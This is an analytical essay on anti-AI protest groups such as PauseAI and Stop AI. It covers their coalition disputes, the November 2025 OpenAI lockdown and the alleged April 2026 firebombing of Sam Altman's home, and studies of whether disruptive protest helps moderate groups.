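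People may stay on the stepping stone, though. Irreplaceable asks for a public say in how AI is used, a share in the economic benefits and, last, a "slowdown" to prevent systems that pose existential risks. Local organisers and reporters tended to pick whichever part they cared about:

- FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* described the October walkout as an attempt to freeze data centres.
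- In Tallahassee, students told reporters mainly about surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*.
- Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* quotes an organiser who wanted a moratorium covering the state of Colorado, which would do little about a global race.

Some people in AI safety think this drift defeats the purpose. They argue that stopping every major lab in the world is so drastic that politicians will only sign a treaty to do it if they understand what superintelligence is and why nobody can control it. They don't think a coalition that talks mostly about water bills will teach politicians that. The best reply is that politicians rarely act on a danger without pressure from voters, and a few hundred people who fear extinction can't supply much. PauseAI UK tried to get the benefits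 of a coalition without the drift by keeping its own demands and sign-up page for the February march.

The partners also disagree about who should decide. PauseAI wants a pause, while Pull the Plug would leave the decision to a citizens' assembly. The assembly could conclude that AI development should continue, perhaps with better protection for artists. PauseAI would then be campaigning against the result of a process its ally had demanded.

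Party politics may be harder to manage. PauseAI UK describes itself as strictly non-partisan, but Sunrise's director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, accused technology billionaires of "sending us careening into fascism". A Republican farmer who opposes a nearby data centre is unlikely to join a protest with that message.

### Who are the moderates now?

The part of the movement that uses moderate tactics is now much broader than PauseAI. Stop the AI Race holds lawful marches, and in July the police closed streets for it. Humans in Control (2026) wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American election. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of 350.org, has been its director since August. ControlAI lobbies politicians. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, brought PauseAI and ControlAI together with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA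 and several religious organisations.

Their demands vary more. Humans in Control ultimately wants an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, which is about as drastic as the treaty PauseAI wants. A union may be satisfied with rules on replacing its members with AI. Unlike PauseAI, Sunrise combines fairly conventional complaints about jobs and political money with protests that get its members arrested.

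Outsiders could easily miss these distinctions. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI, but rf-news lists both PauseAI and Stop AI among the groups behind the July march.

Most people have probably never heard of any of the specialist groups, which are small and new, though polls that ask about them by name are hard to find. Irreplaceable launched in late August 2026. In spring 2026, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, perhaps 100 more who turned up fairly reliably, and costs of around £100,000 a year. ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* claims more than 200,000 signatures and the support of over 100 British lawmakers, which is impressive for a lobbying group but doesn't make it widely known. The unions are well known, but not for their views on AI. At the November rally in San Francisco, a Berkeley student quoted by Enikos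 compared the movement to a whisper and urged people to keep whispering together.

This obscurity matters for any radical flank effect, because someone who sees a Stop AI arrest on the news may not know that there is a polite group to compare it with. In the school crossing example, the neighbours had at least met the polite parents.

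## What happens when threats or violence become linked to the movement?

Blockades, fasts and marches depend on bystanders believing that the activists are harmless. Two incidents have tested that belief. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to kill people there. In April 2026, a young man who had posted on the forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Many of the details are still only allegations. The first man disappeared without giving his side, and the second pleaded not guilty.

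### The lockdown at OpenAI

Stop AI's new leader, Matthew Hall, wanted a more hopeful message than the gloomy one Sam Kirchner favoured. Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn say that on Sunday 16 November Kirchner argued with the others about the wording of a message for a demonstration, then left, saying he would pursue his own idea alone. Hall says that Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to hospital, and he later showed a reporter his discharge form.

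Hall says that on Monday Kirchner was apologetic but exasperated by the movement's slow progress, and told him that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members called the police, but nothing came of it. They excluded Kirchner and otherwise dealt with the matter privately for a few days. Early on Friday 21 November he posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. After he missed a court hearing over the February blockade, members went to his flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked with nobody inside. His laptop and phone were there, but his bicycle was gone. They called the police again and warned several AI companies that he might be dangerous.

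OpenAI told its employees to shelter in place that day. Goldman reports that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to several of its offices to "murder people", and Techdirt reports that police later warned he could be armed. There is little public evidence that he had a weapon. In a statement quoted by Wilkins, Stop AI said only that the victim of the assault feared Kirchner "might procure a weapon". Transformer's summary, that Kirchner assaulted someone who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons, goes well beyond that statement. No published account describes him carrying a weapon or approaching an OpenAI office that day.

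Nobody in Stop AI has reported seeing him since. Kaufmyn and another activist, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, at first suspected he was camping somewhere. At the press conference before her 2026 trial, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch, Gazetteer SF reports. His whereabouts were still unknown when the Wall Street Journal investigated the movement that summer, according to Omni's Swedish summary, *Motståndet mot AI växer*.

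### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house early on 10 April 2026. Security staff put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair, and told guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there with a jug of kerosene, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

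Prosecutors say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. It had a section on "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026).

San Francisco's District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, whose office also prosecuted Kaufmyn, charged the suspect in the Altman attack with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, among other offences. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) quotes her calling the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life". He also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), his public defender, Diamond Ward, disputes the most serious charge, calling the case "a property crime at best" and saying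 he was having an acute mental health crisis.

By July she was describing his condition as acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis qualified him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of standing trial, but his lawyers were not pursuing it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial.

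Police have also looked into whether he had help. They were trying to identify a young woman who phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout for him. The call could have an innocent explanation, and nothing made public connects her to any campaign group.

His known links to the protest groups are slight. He joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. According to Fortune (2026), PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence, although it had flagged one as "ambiguous". On 3 December 2025, less than two weeks after the OpenAI lockdown, he wrote that it was "close to midnight" and people should now act. According to The Decoder (2026), a moderator replied that anyone who called for violence faced a ban.

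He also joined Stop AI's public forum some months before the attack. Stop AI says he introduced himself, asked "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", and stopped posting when somebody firmly told him it would. Both groups say he was never a member. They have an interest in saying so, but no published evidence contradicts them, and anyone could join either forum.

### How the groups responded

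Stop AI had the harder task in November, because it was disowning Kirchner, one of its founders. It publicly condemned him and repeated its commitment to nonviolence. An adviser to the group later wrote that he felt responsible for not noticing that Kirchner might go so far. Hall said that Stop AI would try to show people a better future "rather than just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary", and suggested a global general strike.

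The following April, Stop AI, which by then had five co-leaders, announced that it had removed its two best-known founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". It may not have broken completely with one of the two, Guido Reichstadter, who is not accused of violence. He spoke at the group's 2026 press conference for Kaufmyn's trial, where Gazetteer SF took him to be affiliated with the group.

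PauseAI and PauseAI US mostly pointed to rules they already had. After the lockdown, PauseAI disowned Kirchner. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, described its protests as people standing in one place and "maybe speaking a message". PauseAI US also distanced itself from Stop AI. After the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI removed Moreno-Gama from its server and published what it knew about his messages. Holly Elmore stressed that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise, and that Moreno-Gama had taken no further steps to join.

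These rules can keep a group from endorsing or planning violence, but they can't do much about someone who learns that he may not discuss violence on the forum and leaves. If the charges against Moreno-Gama are true, Stop AI's moderator gave him the right answer but did not deter him.

The Center for AI Safety had faced the problem earlier. It hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement in 2025, then quickly parted ways with him when it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. He later started a new organisation to tell the public about the risk of extinction from AI. The episode shows that a mainstream group would enforce a limit on what its staff said, but also that at least one prominent campaigner had crossed it.

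### Who is to blame?

Critics think the groups' message makes violence look justified even when the groups forbid it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but she says insisting that extinction is imminent can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose". City Journal argues that Stop AI and the fringes of the movement gave Kirchner's fixation on violence "a moral rationale".

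The argument has some force, because Stop AI tells people that AI will very probably kill everyone, that the companies know about the danger, and that ordinary politics has not stopped them. Someone who believes all of this might regard an attack on an executive as self-defence. Kaufmyn's necessity defence also compared a small crime with an enormous harm, though she had only sat in front of a door.

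But the conclusion follows only if you also believe violence would work, which is very hard to defend. Several companies are building similar systems, so injuring one chief executive would not end the race, and it would give governments a good reason to treat campaigners as a security problem. Activists can also think killing is wrong whatever it achieves. These are good replies, but they may not reach the person critics are worried about, someone who is frightened, isolated or ill.

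Both men apparently feared extinction. Kirchner often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. The journalist Mills (2026) interviewed Moreno-Gama in January, three months before the attack, and describes a community college student with a part-time job who worried that humanity was about to die out. These accounts support the critics' claim about motive, but they are much weaker evidence that the protest groups caused that fear, or that it would have led to an attack without the psychosis Moreno-Gama's lawyer describes.

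People could also get the idea that AI might cause human extinction from many sources outside the protest groups. Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate of the risk Stop AI often cites, is a Nobel laureate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller. Futurism points out that Altman and Dario Amodei can sound like doomers too. Not all violence connected with AI stems from fear of extinction. In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers".

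Very many people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and almost none of them have attacked anybody, so the message doesn't turn most listeners violent. It could still slightly raise the risk of violence, and across a huge audience a small increase could get someone killed. Nobody has measured whether such an increase exists.

The worry extends beyond the movement's opponents. Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism who has appeared on Stop AI's podcast, warned well before the lockdown that people in AI safety might start talking about targeted killings, mainly because of Yudkowsky's writing.

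The groups answer that desperate people need something useful to do. Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly supports this. He says the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, and he thinks ignoring AI's opponents could also cause resentment. He warns against grouping those who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

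Kirchner's case counts against the outlet theory. He had more of an outlet than almost anyone in the movement, having founded a group, led blockades and been arrested. According to Hall, he gave up on nonviolence because it was too slow. Sorgen had sometimes told him to tone things down and take a breath. She sympathised because people's indifference had left her deeply depressed when she was a young anti-nuclear protester. For some people, protest that changes nothing may make despair worse.

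There is better evidence that organised groups can notice and report a member who may become violent. Kirchner's colleagues saw the change in him, called the police twice and contacted the companies he might have targeted, and City Journal credits them for this. A man who spent those months alone with his fears might have had nobody to notice. The outlet theory could still be true of other members, but it can't be tested because no one knows how many of them would have become violent without the group.

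### What does violence do to public support?

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, told Transformer that violence can bring a whole movement down "because suddenly the movement feels tarnished". Most of the relevant research also suggests that violence harms movements, but it covers riots and armed groups, which involve far more people than either AI episode.

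In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He found that the Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties close to nonviolent protests. Nonviolent protests moved news coverage and public opinion towards civil rights most when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about crime and order.

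Places that had riots differed in many other ways from places that didn't, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violence. After the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, violent protests broke out in more than a hundred American cities, but there were fewer where it rained. Rain that week should not have affected how people voted in November except by keeping rioters indoors, so it works a little like a random experiment. Wasow estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency. The range is wide, and the method fails if rain was related to the vote in some other way, which is a general objection to studies that use the weather in this way.

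At least one riot, by contrast, made people living nearby more willing to vote for spending on public schools. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019) found this shift by comparing ballot results before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. It happened partly because the riot led new Democratic voters to register. Violence can therefore increase local support for a policy, particularly when many residents share the rioters' grievance.

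*'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'* (Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza, 2019) examines how a riot affected support for 15-M, the largely peaceful campaign against austerity that had filled Spanish squares in 2011. The riot, over the eviction of squatters from a former bank, began in Barcelona in May 2016 while interviewers were conducting a survey there that asked about support for 15-M. Support was about 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riot than among those interviewed before it. Committed supporters barely changed their minds, and the drop came from weaker supporters and people outside the movement. The comparison assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, and it shows only a short-term reaction in one city.

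That result should worry PauseAI more than Stop AI, because it suggests that a mainly peaceful movement can lose support because of somebody else's violence. The people it loses are also the ones a small campaign most needs to recruit.

In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that an armed struggle alongside a campaign had no positive effect on its chances overall. Like the campaigns behind the 3.5 per cent rule, these had very large aims. Campaigns with an armed struggle alongside them tended to have fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants succeeded less often. The link between armed struggle and lower participation is a correlation, and a brutal government could drive some opponents to take up arms while frightening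 the rest off the streets. In the case studies, armed groups clearly hurt the uprising in Burma in 1988 but had mixed effects in South Africa in the 1980s and early 1990s.

None of this research applies very well to a lone attacker. Rioters and guerrillas act in groups and often claim to speak for a cause, whereas no AI group planned or defended the attack on Altman's home. Nobody seems to have measured whether the attack changed support for a pause. The July march in San Francisco was at least as large as the one in March, so the attack didn't obviously scare marchers away, but turnout of a few hundred is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

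Studies of roadblocks and sit-ins are an even worse guide to the effects of violence. Wasow found that violent and nonviolent protests in the same period moved voters in opposite directions, so the effect of one may not predict even the direction of the other's. A driver stuck behind a roadblock is annoyed but may still wonder what the protesters want, whereas after a firebombing people think first about who might get hurt next. Violence also gives police grounds to watch the whole movement and cautious supporters a reason to stay home.

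Violence can also force moderate groups to answer questions about acts they had no part in, whereas a blockade might make a group like PauseAI look reasonable by comparison. When Moreno-Gama was arrested, Elmore was flying to Washington for a lawful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters asked her about him, though she had never worked with him.

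## Does a disruptive group raise support for moderate groups in the same cause?

Activists who block roads without hurting anyone often hope that if the public finds them unbearable, it may become more willing to listen to moderate groups in the same cause. Research on nonviolent disruption has mostly found either a small gain for the moderate groups or no change. Alleged violence can instead cause trouble for others in the movement, as in April 2026, when Holly Elmore had to answer questions about a stranger's alleged violence.

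### The civil rights money

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect". In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), he tracked the income of seven major civil rights organisations up to 1970. James Ozden, who ran the research group Social Change Lab, summarises the results in *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*, published by Waging Nonviolence. Donations to the movement rose to roughly five to seven times their initial level around the peak of radical protest in the early 1960s, when Freedom Riders rode buses through the South to defy segregation. Most of the new money came from elite white donors. More of it went to moderate organisations such as the NAACP, which worked mainly through lobbying and the courts, than to radical ones such as the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee.

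Haines argued against the idea of a "white backlash", in which Black militancy drove white supporters away from the whole movement. Such a backlash should have reduced donations to moderate groups too. Donations are also a stricter test of support than opinion polls, because donors have to give up money.

But the timing can't show that the radicals caused the donations. Segregation was in the news for many reasons, and Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that cause and effect could run the other way. A group may become more disruptive because a moderate rival is already winning most of the support, which would make it look as though the disruption had caused the rival's success.

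Rich donors may also react differently from voters. Haines's data include the late 1960s, when, by Omar Wasow's estimate, riots were moving white voters towards the Republicans. A riot could have led a foundation to give money to the NAACP while also leading suburban voters to choose Nixon.

In *Radical Flank Effects*, a later encyclopaedia entry, Haines says radical groups can harm moderate ones as well as help them. He defines a group as radical or moderate by how legitimate its aims, language and tactics seem to outsiders. By that standard Martin Luther King's organisation was radical in its day, although people now tend to remember him as a moderate. Ozden notes that more than 60 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of King in 1966.

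### How it could help, and how it could hurt

The simplest explanation for a positive effect is contrast, as when the parents with the petition seemed reasonable beside the ones sitting in the road. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they more easily identify with a group that seems restrained, and then support it. A writer for Waging Nonviolence (2023) who interviewed 12 members of Just Stop Oil says the group had engaged with the theory through books such as Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*.

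Disruption may also draw attention to an issue, which moderate groups can use. For this reason, Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, from the University of Hamburg, suggests that radical and moderate groups should emphasise the same grievances. But the attention may stay on the disruptive group. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) counted British newspaper articles from March 2022 to March 2025 and found many more about Just Stop Oil than about Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. Even in April 2023, when Extinction Rebellion brought tens of thousands of people to Parliament for The Big One, Just Stop Oil's far smaller protests got more coverage.

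Bargaining influences the people in power rather than the public. A government that gives in to a blockade rewards law-breaking and invites more of it, so it may prefer to make a deal with a group that has never blocked anything. That group can ask for more because both sides know that a disruptive group is also protesting.

In a comment on Social Change Lab's summary of its research, a climate activist in Singapore described staging a protest that counted as radical there, so that officials would have to deal with radicals as well as moderates. Even a one-person protest in Singapore needs police permission, and all the climate groups there used moderate tactics. In early 2020 the government had no firm date for net zero and a carbon tax of $5. After a year of controversy and organising, it announced a 2050 target and an $80 tax. But many governments adopted 2050 targets around then, and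 the activist had put the chance of affecting the debate at only 1 per cent.

Opinion surveys can't test the bargaining explanation, since bargaining could work without changing any voter's mind. Haines's funding data come closer to testing it, because wealthy donors who wanted a civil rights movement they could deal with had a good reason to fund the NAACP.

Moderate groups benefit from contrast only if people tell them apart from the radicals. If people don't, their dislike of the radicals may spread to everyone in the cause. Opponents have a reason to encourage this guilt by association. Berglund and colleagues describe how the British government and right-leaning newspapers tried to connect Just Stop Oil with the Labour Party, then in opposition. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which the Green Party got fewer votes in places near environmental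 sabotage.

### Two experiments with invented groups

Simpson and colleagues tested which reaction is stronger in two online experiments using fictional activist groups. Participants read about one group, answered questions about it, and then read about a second group with moderate tactics and demands. Everyone read the same description of the second group, so any difference in how people rated it had to come from what they had read about the first.

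The researchers wrote four versions of the opening group, combining moderate or radical demands with moderate or radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment (1,116 people), the group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals and using animal products. Its activists either held peaceful demonstrations and teach-ins or blocked traffic and doused streets and meat lorries with blood and entrails, with some advocating violence. In the climate experiment (1,656 people), the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched and taught or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

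Radical tactics helped the moderate group in both experiments. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale with radical tactics and 5.01 without them. In the climate experiment, it was 73.2 on a 100-point scale with radical tactics and 69.3 without them. The researchers measured willingness to attend the group's events or sign its petitions only in the climate experiment, where it was 53.1 with radical tactics and 48.9 without them.

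In both experiments the difference in support was small, about 0.14 standard deviations. This means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54 per cent of the time.

Radical demands did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment, though people in the animal rights experiment identified with it slightly more. The demands did hurt the group that made them. Calling for an end to all animal products lowered support for the radical group by nearly two points out of seven, about twice as much as its tactics did. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to what activists do than to what they demand.

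Radical tactics also helped the moderate group less when the group using them had radical demands. In the animal rights experiment, the tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points when the radicals' demands were moderate, but by only 0.05 when they were radical. In the climate experiment, the increases were 5.1 and 2.6 points. Either difference could be due to chance, but both are in the same direction, and Simpson and colleagues say that real radical flanks typically combine radical tactics with radical demands.

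Participants' other answers were consistent with the contrast explanation. After reading about radical tactics, people rated the moderate group's own tactics as less radical and identified with it more. Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted alike. The climate experiment also found slight evidence of guilt by association. People who had read about radical tactics tended to think that others approved of the moderate group, and once the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining effect of the tactics on support was negative.

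Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure probably made participants more likely to contrast the groups, because they read about them in quick succession. Someone who sees a blockade on the news three months before getting a charity's leaflet may have forgotten which group did what. Ozden writes that this kind of research has found the effect only for nonviolent radicals, but the radical activists in these experiments threw bottles at cars. The experiments are therefore only an indirect guide to the effect of a sit-down protest.

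### A week on the M25

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real nonviolent blockade. Simpson had led the earlier experiments, and Ozden was also a co-author.

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil supporters climbed the gantries over the M25, often one or two to a gantry, and brought traffic to a halt. This was the disruption that later put Roger Hallam in prison for planning it. The researchers knew the dates beforehand, so the polling company YouGov could question a representative sample of the public before and after:

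- On Friday 4 November, 1,741 people answered the first survey.
- From Monday 7 to Friday 11 November, Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway.
- From 14 to 21 November, 1,415 of the same people answered again.

Survey respondents said how much they had heard about Just Stop Oil, whether they supported various climate policies, and how they felt about Friends of the Earth, a large environmental organisation with broadly similar goals and moderate tactics. The share who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Social Change Lab puts this rise at 1.75 million people, but that figure seems to include children. Among British adults, 2.6 percentage points is closer to 1.4 million people.

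Support for Friends of the Earth could have risen for many reasons, so the researchers tested whether the change was linked to growing awareness of Just Stop Oil. They subtracted each person's first answers from the second and found that each extra one-point rise in awareness went with an extra rise of 0.14 points in identification with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points in support for it. Chance alone would rarely produce links this strong (p = 0.004 and 0.007), even allowing for the number of tests.

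Comparing changes in the same people over time is much better than comparing different people at one moment. A keen environmentalist probably knows about Just Stop Oil and likes Friends of the Earth, but that was true on both dates, so subtracting the first set of answers from the second removes its effect.

Growing awareness explains only part of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth, though. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on average. If the estimates are on the survey's own scales, as they appear to be, that would raise average support by about 0.02 points, but support rose by 0.06. Something else would then account for roughly two-thirds of the increase, and the headline figure of 2.6 percentage points overstates what Just Stop Oil may have done.

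### Was it really Just Stop Oil?

COP27, the United Nations climate conference held from 6 to 18 November, is the obvious alternative explanation. Support for climate policies also rose between the surveys, which Social Change Lab attributes mostly to the conference. Someone who followed climate news during those two weeks would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to environmental charities for reasons unrelated to the group.

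Social Change Lab replies that a general surge of interest in the climate should have made people warm to climate policies too. But people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became slightly less favourable to those policies, by an amount that could be chance. That makes a general surge of interest a less likely explanation. Other explanations remain possible because people were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockade. For example, someone whose friend had just joined an environmental group might have started to notice Just Stop Oil and to like Friends of the Earth at the same time.

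The study also relies on people's own reports of which groups they had heard of, and many exaggerated. The share who said they had heard of Just Stop Oil rose from 87 per cent before the blockade to 92 per cent after it. But Ozden told a commenter that around 60 per cent also claimed to have heard of made-up organisations, which the researchers had included as a check.

The commenter worried that the survey had picked up people's wish to seem well informed about the environment, and that people with this wish also say they support Friends of the Earth. Subtracting one survey's results from the other's would remove the influence of this wish if it stayed the same between surveys. But it could produce the same pattern as a real effect if it grew, perhaps because the first survey had made people self-conscious about how little they knew.

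The same commenter doubted whether everyone who claimed to know Just Stop Oil knew that its tactics were radical. Ozden reasonably answered that the survey had included a short description of each group, but this means the survey presented the groups side by side, much as the experiments had. Social Change Lab concedes that this could have made the groups seem more different, and that the effect might be weaker among people who had not been asked to compare them.

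Social Change Lab had done polling for Just Stop Oil's campaign earlier that year, which may also raise questions about its independence. But it registered its plans for the M25 study in advance and published the data and code, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

The blockade may also have pushed people further apart on climate policy. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with lower support for climate policies among people who identified weakly with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who identified strongly. An economist objected in the comments that the clearest evidence for this pattern compares different people, who may also differ in other ways. Ozden agreed that this comparison could not show cause and effect, and pointed to the analysis of changes within each person. The pattern there was similar but could easily be due to chance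 (p = 0.14).

Any gain for Friends of the Earth was in opinion only. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to sign a petition for the organisation, donate to it or attend one of its events. Social Change Lab had found a rise of 1.7 percentage points in willingness to take climate action after Just Stop Oil's April 2022 campaign against oil depots. It suspects the public thought disrupting the oil industry was more legitimate than disrupting motorists. The M25 study covered little more than two weeks, so the gain for Friends of the Earth could have disappeared soon afterwards.

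Social Change Lab has since described the result more confidently than the design allows. Its director, Sam Nadel, wrote in Big Issue that awareness of the protest "made people more likely to support Friends of the Earth". The paper's title describes the protests only as "linked to" the increase. Berglund and colleagues say that surveys around real events have supported the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

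### Studies that found no gain

A German experiment found that a blockade neither helped nor hurt the protesters' allies. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, ran it in June 2023, when Last Generation was blocking roads in Berlin and angry drivers were sometimes dragging or kicking its activists. They registered their plan in advance and randomly gave 1,698 people one of three news reports about a protest near the transport ministry:

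- protesters demonstrated in a park without blocking anything
- protesters blocked the street next to the park
- protesters blocked the street and a driver used force against them

On a scale from 1 to 11, people rated the demonstration in the park 8.0 on average, the blockade 5.9, and the blockade with the driver's attack 5.6. But they rated the protesters' demands about the same in every version. Their feelings about climate activists in general, Last Generation, and Fridays for Future (the school strike movement, which uses more moderate tactics) did not change noticeably either. Their likelihood of voting for the Greens or any other major party also did not change noticeably.

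The driver's attack didn't win the protesters sympathy. The researchers had expected it to, as attacks on civil rights marchers had in Wasow's research. Green voters rated the protesters' actions lower when a driver attacked the protesters than when they blocked the street without being attacked.

This result is reassuring for activists who worry about damaging their allies, but it is weaker evidence that disruption doesn't help those allies. Everybody in the experiment lived in a country where Last Generation was already notorious, so the experiment tested the effect of reading one more report about a blockade, not the effect of having a radical flank. Almost a quarter of the people who read about the park wrongly remembered the protesters blocking a street, presumably because they had come to expect it. Fewer than 600 people read each version, so the researchers could easily have missed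 an effect as small as the one in the American experiments. The participants, recruited through social media and an email list, were also more male and more left-wing than the country as a whole.

Dasch and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the effect of a violent group. They asked 485 people in Britain to read about a dispute over vegetarian catering at an invented university. Support for a peaceful group was 0.50 standard deviations higher when a second group had harassed people and injured a security guard than when both groups were peaceful. This effect was much larger than the one Simpson and colleagues found. But when 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking, the increase was only 0.16 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

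In the American study, people instead supported a violent group less when it was paired with a peaceful group than when both groups were violent. The peaceful group gained support among participants who already sympathised with environmental causes but not among the others, though the difference between these two sets of participants was not statistically significant.

*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the catering study and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). It had only 127 participants, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4. That counts against a gain as large as 0.50 but leaves open whether there was a small gain or none. Kane warns that his participants were less conservative than the original participants and that his two groups differed in education by chance. The replication also wasn't a close one, because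 it recruited Americans and the original recruited Britons.

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two more experiments, by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and sprayed it with paint. Those who read about the radical tactics supported the activists less, but the researchers found no evidence that the tactics reduced support for the wider climate movement.

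### When has the effect appeared?

| Study | Participants | What the radicals did | Effect on support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Blocked traffic, threw blood, some advocated violence | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Damaged property, threw stones | Up 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 485 | Harassed people, injured a guard | Up 0.50 |
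| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 | Rioted, vandalised property | Up 0.16, possibly chance |
| Kane, catering | 127 | Harassed people, injured a guard | Up 0.03, probably chance |
| Ostarek and colleagues, M25 | 1,415 | Disrupted a motorway | From 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, partly for other reasons |
| Joly and colleagues, Berlin | 1,698 | Blocked a street | No detectable change in feelings about Fridays for Future |

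Support for moderate groups rose most clearly when people were told about both groups. In the American experiments, the catering study and the M25 survey, each participant learned about a radical group and a moderate one within minutes. Joly and colleagues described a single protest, asked about other groups only afterwards, and found no effect. The fracking study and Kane's replication don't fit this pattern, since they also presented the groups side by side. But if the pattern is real, a moderate group that nobody has heard of would gain little support from another group's blockade.

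The moderate groups that gained were also mostly popular to begin with. Half the British public already supported Friends of the Earth, and the invented groups in the American experiments scored about 5 out of 7 and 70 out of 100. A commenter on Social Change Lab's summary warned against applying the M25 result to causes with only minority support. Ozden replied that most people have no firm view on such issues, so disruption forces them to form one. He accepted that some would oppose the cause, and that there was little good evidence on whether supporters would outnumber opponents.

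Tactics seem to matter more than demands, but only Simpson and colleagues separated their effects. It is less clear how disruptive the tactics need to be. The largest gain in support followed an invented story involving harassment and an injury, whereas the real riot in Barcelona reduced support for the mainly peaceful 15-M movement. Reading about an invented incident may be too mild an experience to show how people react to a real one.

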